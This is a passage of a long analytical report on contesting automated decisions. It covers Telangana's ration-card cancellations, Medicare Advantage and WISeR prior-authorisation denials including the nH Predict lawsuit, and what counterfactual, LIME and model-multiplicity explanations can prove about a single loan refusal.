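The Al Jazeera investigation reports that between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards and refused 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The first figure comes from the state, which put the total at 1,861,171 in a sworn statement of June 2020 quoted in The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana’s poor of food rations amid lockdown* (2020).

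But the same statement shows that the state cancelled about 1,171,000 of these cards in 2014, two years before it introduced Samagra Vedika for rations. The system could therefore have caused at most 690,000 cancellations, or 37%, and probably fewer. Officials used 17 criteria, some of which had nothing to do with matching names. They cancelled one family's card in 2016 and another's in 2017 because nobody had collected rations for six months. Both families told The Caravan that they had tried, but the machine at the shop could not read their fingerprints. Even in Bee's case, the mistaken match explains the 2021 refusal but not necessarily the 2016 cancellation.

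Families learned at the ration shop that their cards had been cancelled. An official told The Caravan anonymously that the law required a notice, but that there were too many cancellations for sending one to be practical. The official said that if a family came to the office with a genuine case, staff would check it and issue a new card. Cost is a weak reason for not sending notices, because even at 20 rupees, a letter would cost less than 5% of what one month's rice was worth to Bee and her husband.

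The Hans India's *Hyderabad* reports that officials also turned down 106,818 new applications in a single July, and that lawyers and ASEEM found many cases where nobody had visited the family. An official replied that the applicants were ineligible, or had moved and left unclear details.

### The petition and the Supreme Court's order

S. Q. Masood, an activist who runs ASEEM, filed a public-interest petition in the High Court in April 2020, during India's first Covid lockdown. Such a petition lets one person sue on behalf of many, so the families did not need lawyers of their own. In May the court ordered the state to reissue all the cards it had cancelled without notice. Two families named in the petition still had no cards in August. In March 2021 the court dismissed the petition because the lockdown was over.

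Masood appealed, and the Supreme Court of India heard the case on 27 April 2022. The judges told the state, "You cannot cancel before verification" (Chowdhury, 2022, *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification*). Their order in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (Supreme Court of India, 2022) directed the state to verify in the field all the cards it had cancelled under central government directives of 2016. It also required the state's most senior civil servant to explain what checks officials had made before cancelling, and officials to consider cardholders' complaints without undue delay.

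Under the order, a person could look at a family's house and see that there was no car, which is not possible in an appeal to a database. But the Court left the rechecking to the same government, set no deadline beyond "expeditiously", and did not restore the cards in the meantime.

In Siasat.com's *Hyderabad*, the official in charge of the city's recheck said that her office had to verify about 163,000 cards and had planned to finish in 15 days, though rain might delay it. That plan meant checking nearly 11,000 cards a day. If each visit took 20 minutes including travel, the work would need almost 500 officials doing nothing else.

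### What 7.5% means

By July 2022, the latest month for which the Al Jazeera investigation found data, the state had received 491,899 applications for verification. It had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. A household's card covers about three people on average, so the approvals affected some 50,000 people.

The investigation takes the result as evidence that at least 7.5% of the cards were wrongfully rejected. That figure applies only to the applications officials had processed, which were about 11% of the 1.9 million cancelled cards. Officials had not examined the rest, so even if every recheck decision was correct, the share of all cancellations that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.8% to 90%. It is very unlikely to be near 90%. Nobody reapplies for a duplicate card or for a cardholder who has died, so the cards that nobody asked about probably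 include a large share of the correct cancellations.

The recheck may also have missed families whose cards were wrongly cancelled. The totals don't show whether officials visited each home or only searched the databases again, and a family they rejected had the same difficulties as Bee in proving them wrong. Officials judged whether households qualified in 2022, though some families' circumstances must have changed since they lost their cards.

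The 7.5% is also a poor measure of Samagra Vedika's accuracy, because the recheck included cards the state had cancelled for other reasons. The government claimed that its system attaches a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of all cases. The reporters concluded that the real margin of error is much higher, but the two percentages measure different things.

The government's claim is itself ambiguous, because the 5% could be a share of car tags or of all families. Suppose 50,000 of a million families own a car and the system identifies all of them. If 5% of the car tags are wrong, about 2,600 families have a stranger's car on their record. If 5% of all families get a wrong tag, 50,000 do, as many as actually own a car. The first system might be tolerable with a good appeal process, but in the second, half of all refusals based on car ownership would be wrong.

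The result was very different in Haryana, another Indian state. Its chief minister admitted that 44,050 (70%) of the 63,353 pensioners removed through the state's Family ID database were eligible, according to The Reporters' Collective. A 102-year-old man whom the database listed as dead staged a wedding procession to show that he was alive.

### The state's defence

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's IT department, told the reporters that the old system of home visits had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, with officials taking bribes or diverting food and some claimants lying. His argument is serious because a return to home visits would also restore inspectors' power to demand money for a favourable report. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme* supports part of it. The audit found that Telangana's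 pension scheme relied on a 2014 household survey containing information that families had declared themselves without authenticated evidence.

In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), Ranjan said that the algorithm now filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before, and that staff personally checked the cases of genuine applicants it had missed. He added that Al Jazeera had found only one wrongly excluded applicant, but by then the state had approved 15,471 applications in its own recheck. The 95% figure covers only spurious applications, so it doesn't measure how many honest families the system refuses.

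Outsiders could not check these claims. The state refused to disclose the source code and data formats because Posidex had rights over them. According to Amnesty International, the state did not consider whether the public interest outweighed the company's, as India's freedom of information law allows. A reporter who was promised a demonstration got a fast slide show instead and could not take a copy. Amnesty International spent a year preparing to feed invented records into EntityMatch, the Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based, to see which it would match. Amnesty gave up because access cost too much.

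### Who should have to find the mistakes

If each family has to appeal, the state spends time only on those who complain, but appealing can be hard. Bee needed a charity, a stranger's registration number and eventually a lawyer, and she still had no card. Families who can't find such help stay recorded in the database as cases of prevented fraud.

Rechecking everyone removes that burden, but it is expensive. At an hour per visit, 1.9 million cards would keep about 1,150 officials busy for a year. If 7.5% of the cancellations were wrong, officials would make 13 visits for each mistake they found. At an illustrative salary of 600,000 rupees a year, finding each mistake would cost about 4,800 rupees, or ten months of Bee's rice subsidy. That is worth spending if the family would otherwise go without the subsidy for seven years. If only 1% were wrong, finding each mistake would cost 36,000 rupees,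 or more than six years of the subsidy.

The Court had ordered Telangana to check all the cards, but the published results count applications, so the state seems to have reviewed only the cases of families who applied. Masood told South First that the state later informed the Court that about a million people had reapplied.

A cheaper method would be to tell families the specific fact behind the decision and make the state prove it. The state could write that a car with a certain registration number appears under the husband's name, and that the card will stay valid until an official has checked. If the family denies owning the car, a clerk can compare the registered owner's date of birth and father's name with the husband's. This would take minutes, and officials would only have to visit homes when the records were inconclusive. Families would still have to reply, so the state would also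 need to visit a random sample of those who did not. The method works badly for income, the second reason officials gave Bee, because poor families can rarely document it.

### New cards and new checks

A new state government took office in December 2023, and the next month it was using the same technology to process new applications, according to South First. It began issuing new cards in large numbers in 2025. South First's *No bribes, no brokers* (2025) reports that a batch of more than 561,000 that July brought the total to 9.56 million. By July 2026, 10.54 million cards covered 34 million people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet*. These totals don't show how many of the new cards went to families whose old cards had been cancelled.

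Officials have also gone back to checking in person. Deccan Chronicle's *New ration cards being issued after 10 years in TG* describes field surveys of pending applications, so at least some families now get a visit before the decision. In May 2025 the minister for food supplies told districts to prioritize physically verifying existing cards and to deactivate fraudulent ones (UNI, *Telangana Minister directs officials to deactivate fraudulent ration cards*, 2025).

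Cardholders have to confirm their identity biometrically to keep receiving food. The deadline was 31 July 2026, but in early October only 81.78% of these checks were complete in Hyderabad district, according to Andhrajyothy's *2 నెలలైనా 63శాతమే!* (2026). People whose fingerprints a machine can't read could lose their rations again.

The state is also extending automated checks to housing. Hyderabad News Hunt's *Telangana targets one lakh Indiramma houses with AI-driven verification* describes how officials link each applicant's Aadhaar number, India's biometric identity number, to several databases before the state pays construction bills. Matching on a unique number should prevent mix-ups between people with similar names, but a clerk who mistypes one digit can attach a stranger's record, and the applicant would have no similar name to help her work out what went wrong.

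Across India, states cancelled 24.9 million ration cards between 2020 and 2025. Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* (2025) reports that the central government told Parliament it had received no complaints of wrongful deletion. But the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution has also told Parliament that the states are responsible for deciding eligibility, so a family would normally complain to the state that cancelled its card.

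## Health insurance denials in US Medicare

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for treatment itself, through contractors that process the claims. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer to cover the person. More than half of people on Medicare now have a private plan, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

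Private Medicare plans require doctors to get approval, called prior authorisation, before many treatments. Plans use it to avoid paying for care that a patient doesn't need. Insurers handled 52.8 million requests in 2024, or 1.7 per member, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Traditional Medicare required approval for only a few services and handled about two requests per 100 people.

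### Five levels of appeal

A patient whose private Medicare plan refuses a treatment first asks the plan to reconsider. The plan usually has 30 days to decide about care the patient has not yet had, 60 days for a bill, and 72 hours in urgent cases, according to Moneywise. If the plan stands by its refusal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer that works for Medicare. The patient can then appeal to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court. The judge and the court only hear disputes above a minimum sum. Traditional Medicare also has five levels of appeal, starting with the contractor that refused the claim. Patients have 120 days to begin, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The RFK Jr. Medicare AI Program Already Denying Seniors Care* (2026).

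Patients have a faster way to appeal when their plan stops paying for a nursing home. The plan must give two days' notice, and the patient has until noon on the day before payment ends to request an independent review. The reviewer usually decides within a few days.

A Medicare patient can send in new medical evidence, and someone outside the insurer will read it if the insurer upholds its denial. People refused a relief grant in South Africa or a ration card in Telangana had nothing comparable.

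### The suit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. He had begun physical therapy in a nursing home when his insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying in July because it thought he could safely leave. He and his family lost several appeals and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died almost a year later. Dale Tetzloff, 74, had a stroke, and his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after 20 days. His wife appealed and won, but the insurer stopped paying again after 40 days.

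These accounts come from a complaint the two men's estates filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, as summarised in Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*. The estates allege that the insurer relied on nH Predict, a tool built by its sister company naviHealth. The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients, and estimates how much care the patient should need. The estates call it AI, but this description would also fit an ordinary statistical model.

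An estimate can be right on average and still be a bad rule for ending care. Suppose nH Predict correctly finds that patients like Lokken typically stay 17 days, and that half of them need longer. If the insurer stopped paying for everyone on day 17, it would cut off half of these patients too early. The case therefore depends on how the staff used the estimate.

The complaint alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, which the estates take as proof that the tool is inaccurate and that nobody properly reviews its results. It also alleges that the company kept using the tool because it knew that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal.

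A third allegation, about staff, comes from press reports on naviHealth's internal documents. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, the company set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the estimated days, and employees who missed it risked discipline. Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry. For a single 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours, so the target presumably applied to an average. An employee with 50 such patients could exceed their 850 estimated days by eight or nine, so she could approve ten extra days for one patient only if others left early. This harms no one if some patients recover faster than expected, but the target gives her a reason to decide that patients have recovered early even when they have not. Under the test for real human review in the Uber case, a reviewer who risks punishment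 for departing from the program's result does not have the authority to reject it.

The company denies all this. Its spokesman said that the company uses the tool only to inform families and carers about the help a patient may need, not to make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let the estates argue that the insurer had broken its own contract, which described doctors and clinical staff as the people who decide claims, and excused them from finishing all five levels of appeal before suing. After a dispute over disclosure, the case forced the company to hand over internal information, as Potter reports. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, a blog post, gives 29 April 2026 as the deadline for tens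 of thousands of documents about nH Predict, but it refers to the case by a different name, so the date is uncertain. The families needed a lawsuit lasting more than two years to get evidence that an appeal would not have given them.

Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar class action. A complaint against Cigna alleges that the company's doctors used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one per second.

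### What an 80.7% overturn rate leaves open

Private insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. KFF warns that some reversals may have happened only because the first request lacked a document.

The method for reading an overturn rate from the opening section gives these limits for the share of all refusals that were wrong:

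| Group | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Kaiser's plans only, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

The last row shows why the "90% error rate" that circulates online is a misreading. Even if both alleged numbers are correct, the tool could be almost always right or almost always wrong. The 0.2% may also be a share of all policyholders, including people who were never denied anything, which would make the calculation invalid. KFF's figures can't resolve this because they count appeals to the insurer, while patients who lose nursing home coverage usually go straight to the independent reviewer.

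A random sample of 250 requests that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused in one week of June 2019 gives a better answer. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that doctors had re-examined these requests and estimated that 13% of such refusals were wrong because the requests met Medicare's rules. The sample is small and several years old, but 13% is far closer to the bottom of the range than to the top. People who appeal therefore probably have stronger cases than those who don't, or send documents that the insurer had not seen. At that rate, insurers would still have wrongly refused about 530,000 requests in 2024.

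Refusal rates are also easy to misread, because an insurer that requires approval only for doubtful treatments will naturally refuse a larger share of requests. In 2024, UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests and Elevance refused 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and Elevance received 3.0, so both refused about 13 requests per 100 members, as did Humana. Centene stands out on both measures, with about 36 refusals per 100 members, and it reversed 95.5% of those that were appealed.

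In 2026, insurers had to publish their own prior authorization figures for the first time. The figures combine all medical services, so a patient can't look up how often a plan refuses nursing home care (KFF, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*). For 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of requests and reversed two-thirds of the refusals that were appealed (Word & Brown, *Insurer Prior Authorization Denial Rates Top 18%*, 2026). UnitedHealth again had the highest refusal rate, at 17% (Hughes, *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*, 2026). These figures are not directly comparable with those for 2024, which came from insurers' filings with the government and covered more insurers.

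### Why so few patients appeal

Some patients don't need to appeal. The doctor may send a new request with the missing document, or agree that a cheaper treatment will do. About a quarter of denials are partial, and a patient who gets 10 of the 14 therapy sessions she asked for may decide that 10 are enough.

For others, the illness itself is the obstacle. Someone recovering from a stroke may be unable to read her insurer's letter, and if her plan stops paying for her nursing home, she has less than two days to find out whom to call. She needs a relative who is free that day or a nursing home willing to help. Then her doctor's office has to send her medical records.

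At Lokken's rates, a family pays at least $400 a day, or $12,000 a month, to keep a patient in the nursing home while an appeal is pending. They get the money back only if they win, and a family without savings can't take that risk even with an 80% chance of winning. They take the patient home, and a ruling in their favour three weeks later comes after the period in which therapy would have helped most.

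Winning a dispute doesn't always settle it. Tetzloff's wife had to contest the same question twice in a few weeks, like the South African applicants who have to correct the same database record every month.

Appeals alone will hardly discourage an insurer from refusing too much. If it refuses 1,000 treatments that cost $5,000 each, then at the 2024 rates it will end up paying for 93 of them after appeals, at a cost of $465,000. It saves more than $4.5 million on the other 907, however many of those refusals were wrong. The insurer still has some reason to be careful, because a member who goes without necessary care may later need an expensive hospital stay that it has to cover.

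### AI-assisted approval comes to traditional Medicare

On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, started a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. In each state a private company uses AI to check whether a request meets Medicare's rules.

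The agency has reasons for the pilot. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* reports that the agency cited an estimate that a quarter of US health spending is waste, and that a Medicare advisory commission had flagged one of the services, a spinal operation called kyphoplasty, as overused. An earlier approval scheme for routine ambulance trips saved about $650 million over four years. The agency said in its Federal Register notice (2025) that the scheme had not led to more emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. This is good evidence about ambulance trips, but those measures would not capture a patient's two-month wait in pain for an injection.

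GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, describes the procedure. The doctor can ask the company for approval before the treatment. A licensed clinician must make any final decision to refuse. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes or ask to discuss it with another clinician. She can also treat the patient without asking for approval, in which case the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

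Patients can formally appeal only after a claim is refused, and there is no claim until they have had the treatment. A nerve stimulator costs $30,000 to $50,000, so a patient who wants an independent ruling must first have the operation and risk the whole bill. Few will do that, and the rest depend on the company reversing its decision. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old man who had been refused treatment for back pain three times since January.

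### What the released records contain

Most of what the public knows about WISeR's first months comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked the agency for its records and got none in time. In its *Complaint* (2026), filed on 25 March, EFF asks a federal court to order their release but does not challenge the pilot itself. The agency has since handed over contracts, status reports, doctors' feedback and its letters to the companies.

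The companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one status report records a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. According to EFF's index of the records, such reports were emailed by the contractors that process Medicare's claims, so the figure comes from inside the programme. That is one extreme case, and hospitals' reports give a better idea of a normal wait. Approvals at the University of Washington's four hospitals went from taking one to three days to taking 15 to 20, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026). Hospitals dislike the pilot and have an interest in stressing its faults, but their figures are consistent with the agency's records.

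Sources disagree on the number of refusals. EFF, citing a status report of 30 March, counts more than 20,000 by two companies in the first three months. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, gives 5,944 for two companies over the same period, also from the released records. One of the two may have misread the table or counted something else, such as all requests. EFF also reports that Virtix, the company for Washington state, refused more requests than it approved.

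*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026), published on 27 October, includes the agency's letters to four of the six companies. These letters contain the most serious findings for anyone who wants to contest a refusal. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) quotes several of them. In February, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. In Arizona the company, Zyter, had sent no decision letters. In March the agency wrote to Virtix about letters that were blank or incomplete. A doctor who gets a blank letter knows the request was refused but can't tell which document to send or which rule to dispute.

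Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical review. That may be true, but patients can't respond to decisions they haven't received.

The Ohio company, Innovaccer, had warned before the launch that its software was unfinished, and said it would approve every request automatically until it was ready. This is a sensible default because the government bears the cost of the delay. But in March, doctors in Ohio were still complaining that they had waited weeks for an answer, and one reported cancelling operations.

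Nobody outside the programme knows how the AI reaches its results. It is also unclear from the records how much the clinicians add. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, a law firm's commentary, reports an allegation that the approval rate was 62% before human review and 84% after it. If that is right, clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not, which would mean they were doing a real review, unlike Uber's team in Kraków. It would also mean the software was wrong, or lacked a document, in more than half of the cases it did not approve.

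### How the companies are paid and supervised

Medicare normally pays its contractors the cost of reviewing claims, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the money it saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. Terzo puts the share at up to 20%. On a $30,000 stimulator, that would be up to $6,000 for a refusal and nothing for an approval.

The payment formula has two main safeguards. A company with poor quality scores loses part of its pay, but only 5% to 10%, according to EFF, or $300 to $600 on the stimulator. A company also loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. In 2022, patients in traditional Medicare appealed 6.4% of refusals and won 28.7% of those appeals, so about one refusal in 54 was reversed. At that rate, reversals would cost a company an average of about $110 per $6,000 payment.

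Resubmission is a stronger check. If the doctor resubmits the request and the company approves it, Medicare pays the claim and the company earns nothing from its first refusal. The company therefore gains most from refusals when doctors give up. Miranda Yaver, a health policy scholar, argues in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (2026) that the pilot mainly creates administrative barriers for patients who need care. The hospital association in Washington complained that only the employee who submitted a request could see its progress in Virtix's portal, so a request stalls when that person is out sick.

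Government supervision worked faster here than in most of the other cases. Within three months the agency had written to four companies, set deadlines and threatened to withhold payments to Innovaccer. It is less clear what happened afterwards. EFF and Representative Suzan DelBene said the agency required Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its faults, but Virtix said it had received no such plan, according to Healthcare Dive. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care.

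Congress may still end the pilot. GAO found in May that the agency should have submitted its notice to Congress before starting the pilot. In July, the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but that bill stalled. The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026.

### Appeals written with AI

Patients have also started to use AI to appeal denials, which Semuels (2026) recommends in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*. A chatbot can explain a denial letter, find the plan's rule on the treatment and draft a reply in a few minutes, which removes much of the paperwork that stops sick people from appealing. It can't obtain a missing scan or doctor's note. It may also invent a medical study, and a reviewer who notices will trust the rest of the letter less.

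There seems to be no published trial of whether such letters make appeals more likely to succeed. A high success rate among users would be weak evidence, because about 80% of appeals to Medicare Advantage insurers succeeded in 2024. A fair test would give the tool to a random half of a group of patients who were refused coverage, then compare how many in each half got the treatment. The main benefit may well be that more people appeal, and comparing success rates only among people who appealed would miss it.

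If each appeal took two hours to review, the roughly 470,000 appeals of 2024 would require about 570 full-time reviewers. If half of all refusals were appealed, insurers would need about 2,500, and medical reviewers are expensive. An insurer could hire them, take longer to decide appeals, or use software to read appeal letters written by other software. It could also issue fewer refusals, since each wrong one would be more likely to be appealed.

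More appeals would also make the statistics more informative. If patients appealed half of all refusals, the gap between the lowest and highest possible share of wrong refusals would shrink from 88.5 percentage points to 50. The overturn rate would probably fall because people with weaker cases would also appeal. Insurers could easily present that fall as proof that their first decisions had improved.

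## What a model's explanation can prove about one decision

People turned down by a computer system usually want to know why, and researchers have built programs that will produce an answer for almost any model. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, which they hoped would help a person understand a decision, give her grounds to contest it and show her how to get a better result next time. The bank letter in the opening section, which told a woman how much more income would have got her the loan, is an example. The bank can work out that figure by feeding its model different incomes and noting where the result changes, without revealing how the model operates.

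Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation can help people contest a decision by making mistakes easier to find. The GDPR lets people correct wrong data, but by the researchers' reading, companies did not have to disclose which data had mattered most. Someone with a large file might have to check tens of thousands of entries. If a bank tells her that her income was too low, she knows to check the income it recorded.

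An explanation that makes no sense might also help someone contest a decision. Selbst and Barocas (2018) observe in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that people mostly rely on intuition to judge from a description of a model whether its decisions are justified. They doubt that this is enough, because people often use machine learning to find patterns that defy intuition.

### Three explanations of one refusal

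Marta, an invented applicant, asks her bank for a €5,000 loan over three years. She earns €2,100 a month, and her file lists two missed payments. The bank's machine-learning model estimates her chance of repaying at 56%, and the bank lends only when that figure is above 60%.

A program finds a counterfactual explanation by changing Marta's income, missed payments and other data, running the model on each version, and keeping the smallest change that would get her accepted. For Marta, this is €300 more income a month. One fewer missed payment would also have been enough, with a result of 62%, but the program counts that as a larger change because missed payments vary much less between customers than incomes do.

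LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) estimates how much each item matters for people like Marta. The program invents several thousand applicants who resemble her, has the model score them, and fits a weighted sum to the scores. In her case, each extra €100 of monthly income adds 1.5 percentage points to the estimated chance of repayment, and each missed payment subtracts 6. Oddly, each extra €100 she asks to borrow adds 0.2.

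An anchor is a set of a few conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision about people like Marta. The program searches for conditions that hold up even when it changes the applicants' other details. Marta's anchor is an income below €2,300 and at least two missed payments. The model refuses 95% of the invented applicants similar to her who meet both conditions.

All of these methods describe how the model behaves around Marta's data. None of them uses any information about whether she would repay.

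### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

Suppose 1,000 people had exactly Marta's data and 580 of them would repay. Their true chance of repaying is 58%, so refusing them all is correct under the bank's 60% minimum, but it is wrong about the 580 who would have repaid. If 700 of the 1,000 would repay, the refusal breaks the bank's own rule, even for the 300 who would default.

Freiesleben and colleagues build their account of contesting on this distinction. They call a decision "normatively" contestable if it is wrong about the person, and "epistemically" contestable if it is wrong given the person's data. An applicant can't expect a bank to know in advance who will repay, but she can hold it to the limit it chose. The researchers' account leaves aside other objections, for example that 60% is too strict or that the data reflect past discrimination.

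### Why a strange explanation proves little about the case

Marta will probably object to the LIME result, since borrowing more should not make a loan safer. People judge such results by rules of thumb. For example, they expect very similar applicants to get the same answer, and they expect that an improvement won't count against anyone. Freiesleben and colleagues generously assume that such a rule is right. They proved that if an explanation breaks it, the model must be wrong somewhere among people with similar data, but the model may still be right about Marta.

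Researchers found an example in German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 borrowers often used for testing. A model refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant for 1,382. If two such similar requests deserve the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

One of their counterexamples, slightly adapted here, shows that a refusal can be correct even when the applicant has a fair complaint about the model. A lender gives applicants a score from 0 to 100 that equals their true percentage chance of repaying, and it wants to approve everyone above 50%. Its model is badly wrong. It doubles every score below 50, and above that its estimates fall back towards zero as scores rise. An applicant with a score of 20 gets an estimate of 40%, and the lender refuses her. A counterfactual explanation tells her that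 with a score of 26 she would have got 52% and the loan. She can fairly complain that six points should not change the decision. But the true chances are 20% and 26%, so the lender should refuse her at either score, and the mistake is the approval at 26.

The rule of thumb may also be wrong. A bank can treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. Very high incomes sometimes come from unstable self-employment, so a higher income can mean higher risk.

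The researchers arrange these findings in four levels, and only the first two justify reversing the decision:

| What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|
| The decision about this person, who would in fact repay | Facts that the model ignored |
| The decision given her data, under the bank's own limit | Wrong input data, or equally good models that disagree |
| A decision about somebody with similar data | A counterfactual or an anchor that breaks a sound rule of thumb |
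| An estimate for somebody with similar data, perhaps without affecting any decision | A LIME result that breaks a sound rule of thumb |

LIME is in the last row because it describes estimates, which can be wrong without crossing the limit. Even this weak conclusion holds only if the weighted sum closely fits the model's scores.

An applicant can learn more from a model's error rates than from a strange explanation. The researchers had let the German Credit model grow without limits, as an example of a model that fits the quirks of its training data. Their published error rates imply that it refused 70 of the 200 people in the test, and that 37 of those 70 were good borrowers. An applicant who knew this would have a strong argument for a second look. The error rates would still not prove that the refusals were wrong given the data, because a bank that loses far more on a default than it earns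 on a repaid loan may sensibly refuse a group of applicants if only 53% of them would repay.

### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues then looked for evidence that, by a bank's own standards, should make it reverse a decision. One kind comes from how developers build models. They choose the type of model and its settings, and a random number often determines where training starts. Equally sensible choices would have produced a different model that is about as accurate overall but may disagree about Marta. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

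Suppose the bank trains 100 such models on the same data, and 38 of them approve her. The 62 that refuse her are wrong if approval is correct given her data, and the 38 that approve her are wrong if refusal is correct. Either way, at least 38% of the models are wrong about her, so the estimated lower bound on the chance that the decision is wrong given her data is 0.38.

The theorem behind this number requires correct input data. All the models must also come from the same development process, use the same data and meet the same standard of performance. The bank must draw them at random without regard to Marta's data, and its own model must also be a random draw from that process. If the bank has a good reason to think its model is better than the others, the bound does not apply.

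The 0.38 is a bound on the chance that the bank's process produces a model that is wrong about Marta, calculated before anyone knows which model the bank will get. It is not the chance that this particular refusal is wrong, which also depends on how likely approval was to be correct. Nor does the bound depend on whether most models approved or refused her. If 90 of the 100 models approved Marta and the bank's own model refused her, she would seem to have a strong case, yet the bound would be only 0.10, because the theorem can't rule out that the 90 are wrong. A bank should therefore report the share of models that would have approved her as well as the bound.

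Small sets of models also understate the disagreement. If a case would split a large set of models evenly and the bank trains only ten, the smaller side will have 38% of them on average instead of 50%. Agreement proves less than disagreement. When all 100 models refuse Marta, the bound is zero, but they can all be wrong because they were trained on the same data and given the same file.

Models can disagree about Marta for different reasons. Their estimates may all lie between 58% and 62%, so small differences determine which side of the limit she falls on. Or they may range from 30% to 85%, which suggests that the data contain little about people like her. Then a reviewer would probably learn a lot by asking her for more information.

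### Wrong data and missing facts

Suppose Marta paid one of the two bills on time and the phone company recorded it as missed. If she proves this, the bank can rerun the model with one missed payment, and the model gives her 62%. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the bank must then approve the loan, because refusing would mean doubting the model it applies to everyone else. To use this argument, Marta needs to see the data the bank used. She also needs what the researchers call "what-if" access, which lets her enter corrected values and see the model's result.

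Her file may also be accurate and still leave out something important. Marta has paid her rent on time for six years, but the model has no field for rent. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on the philosophical principle that a belief should rest on all the available evidence. They also prove that adding facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, given the best possible model for each set of facts. But the bank has no model that includes rent, so Marta has to persuade a person that her rent record raises her chance of repaying enough to change the decision. Some wrong refusals are impossible to correct, such as that of an applicant who will repay only because she wins the lottery.

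An explanation can't reveal a fact missing from the model's data, because the program that writes it uses only that data. In a medical example from *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), the data include age and blood pressure but not smoking, so the program may attribute a smoker's disease to age.

### What EU law may already let people demand

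Freiesleben and colleagues think people in the EU arguably have a right to all this evidence when a decision is solely automated. They base the right to submit new facts on Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets people express their point of view, and what-if access on a broad reading of the right to an explanation. For the disagreement between models, they cite recital 71, under which organisations should use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise errors. Organisations should also correct inaccurate data under this recital, and the researchers think showing people their data is the most direct way to do this.

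These claims vary in strength. Marta can already ask for a copy of her data under Article 15. Her right to submit the rent record is also fairly clear, though the article does not specify how carefully anyone must weigh it. What-if access is more doubtful, because the EU's top court suggested in its Dun & Bradstreet ruling that a single counterfactual could be a sufficient explanation. The claim about disagreement is the weakest because it relies on recitals, which guide how a law is read but are not binding like its articles.

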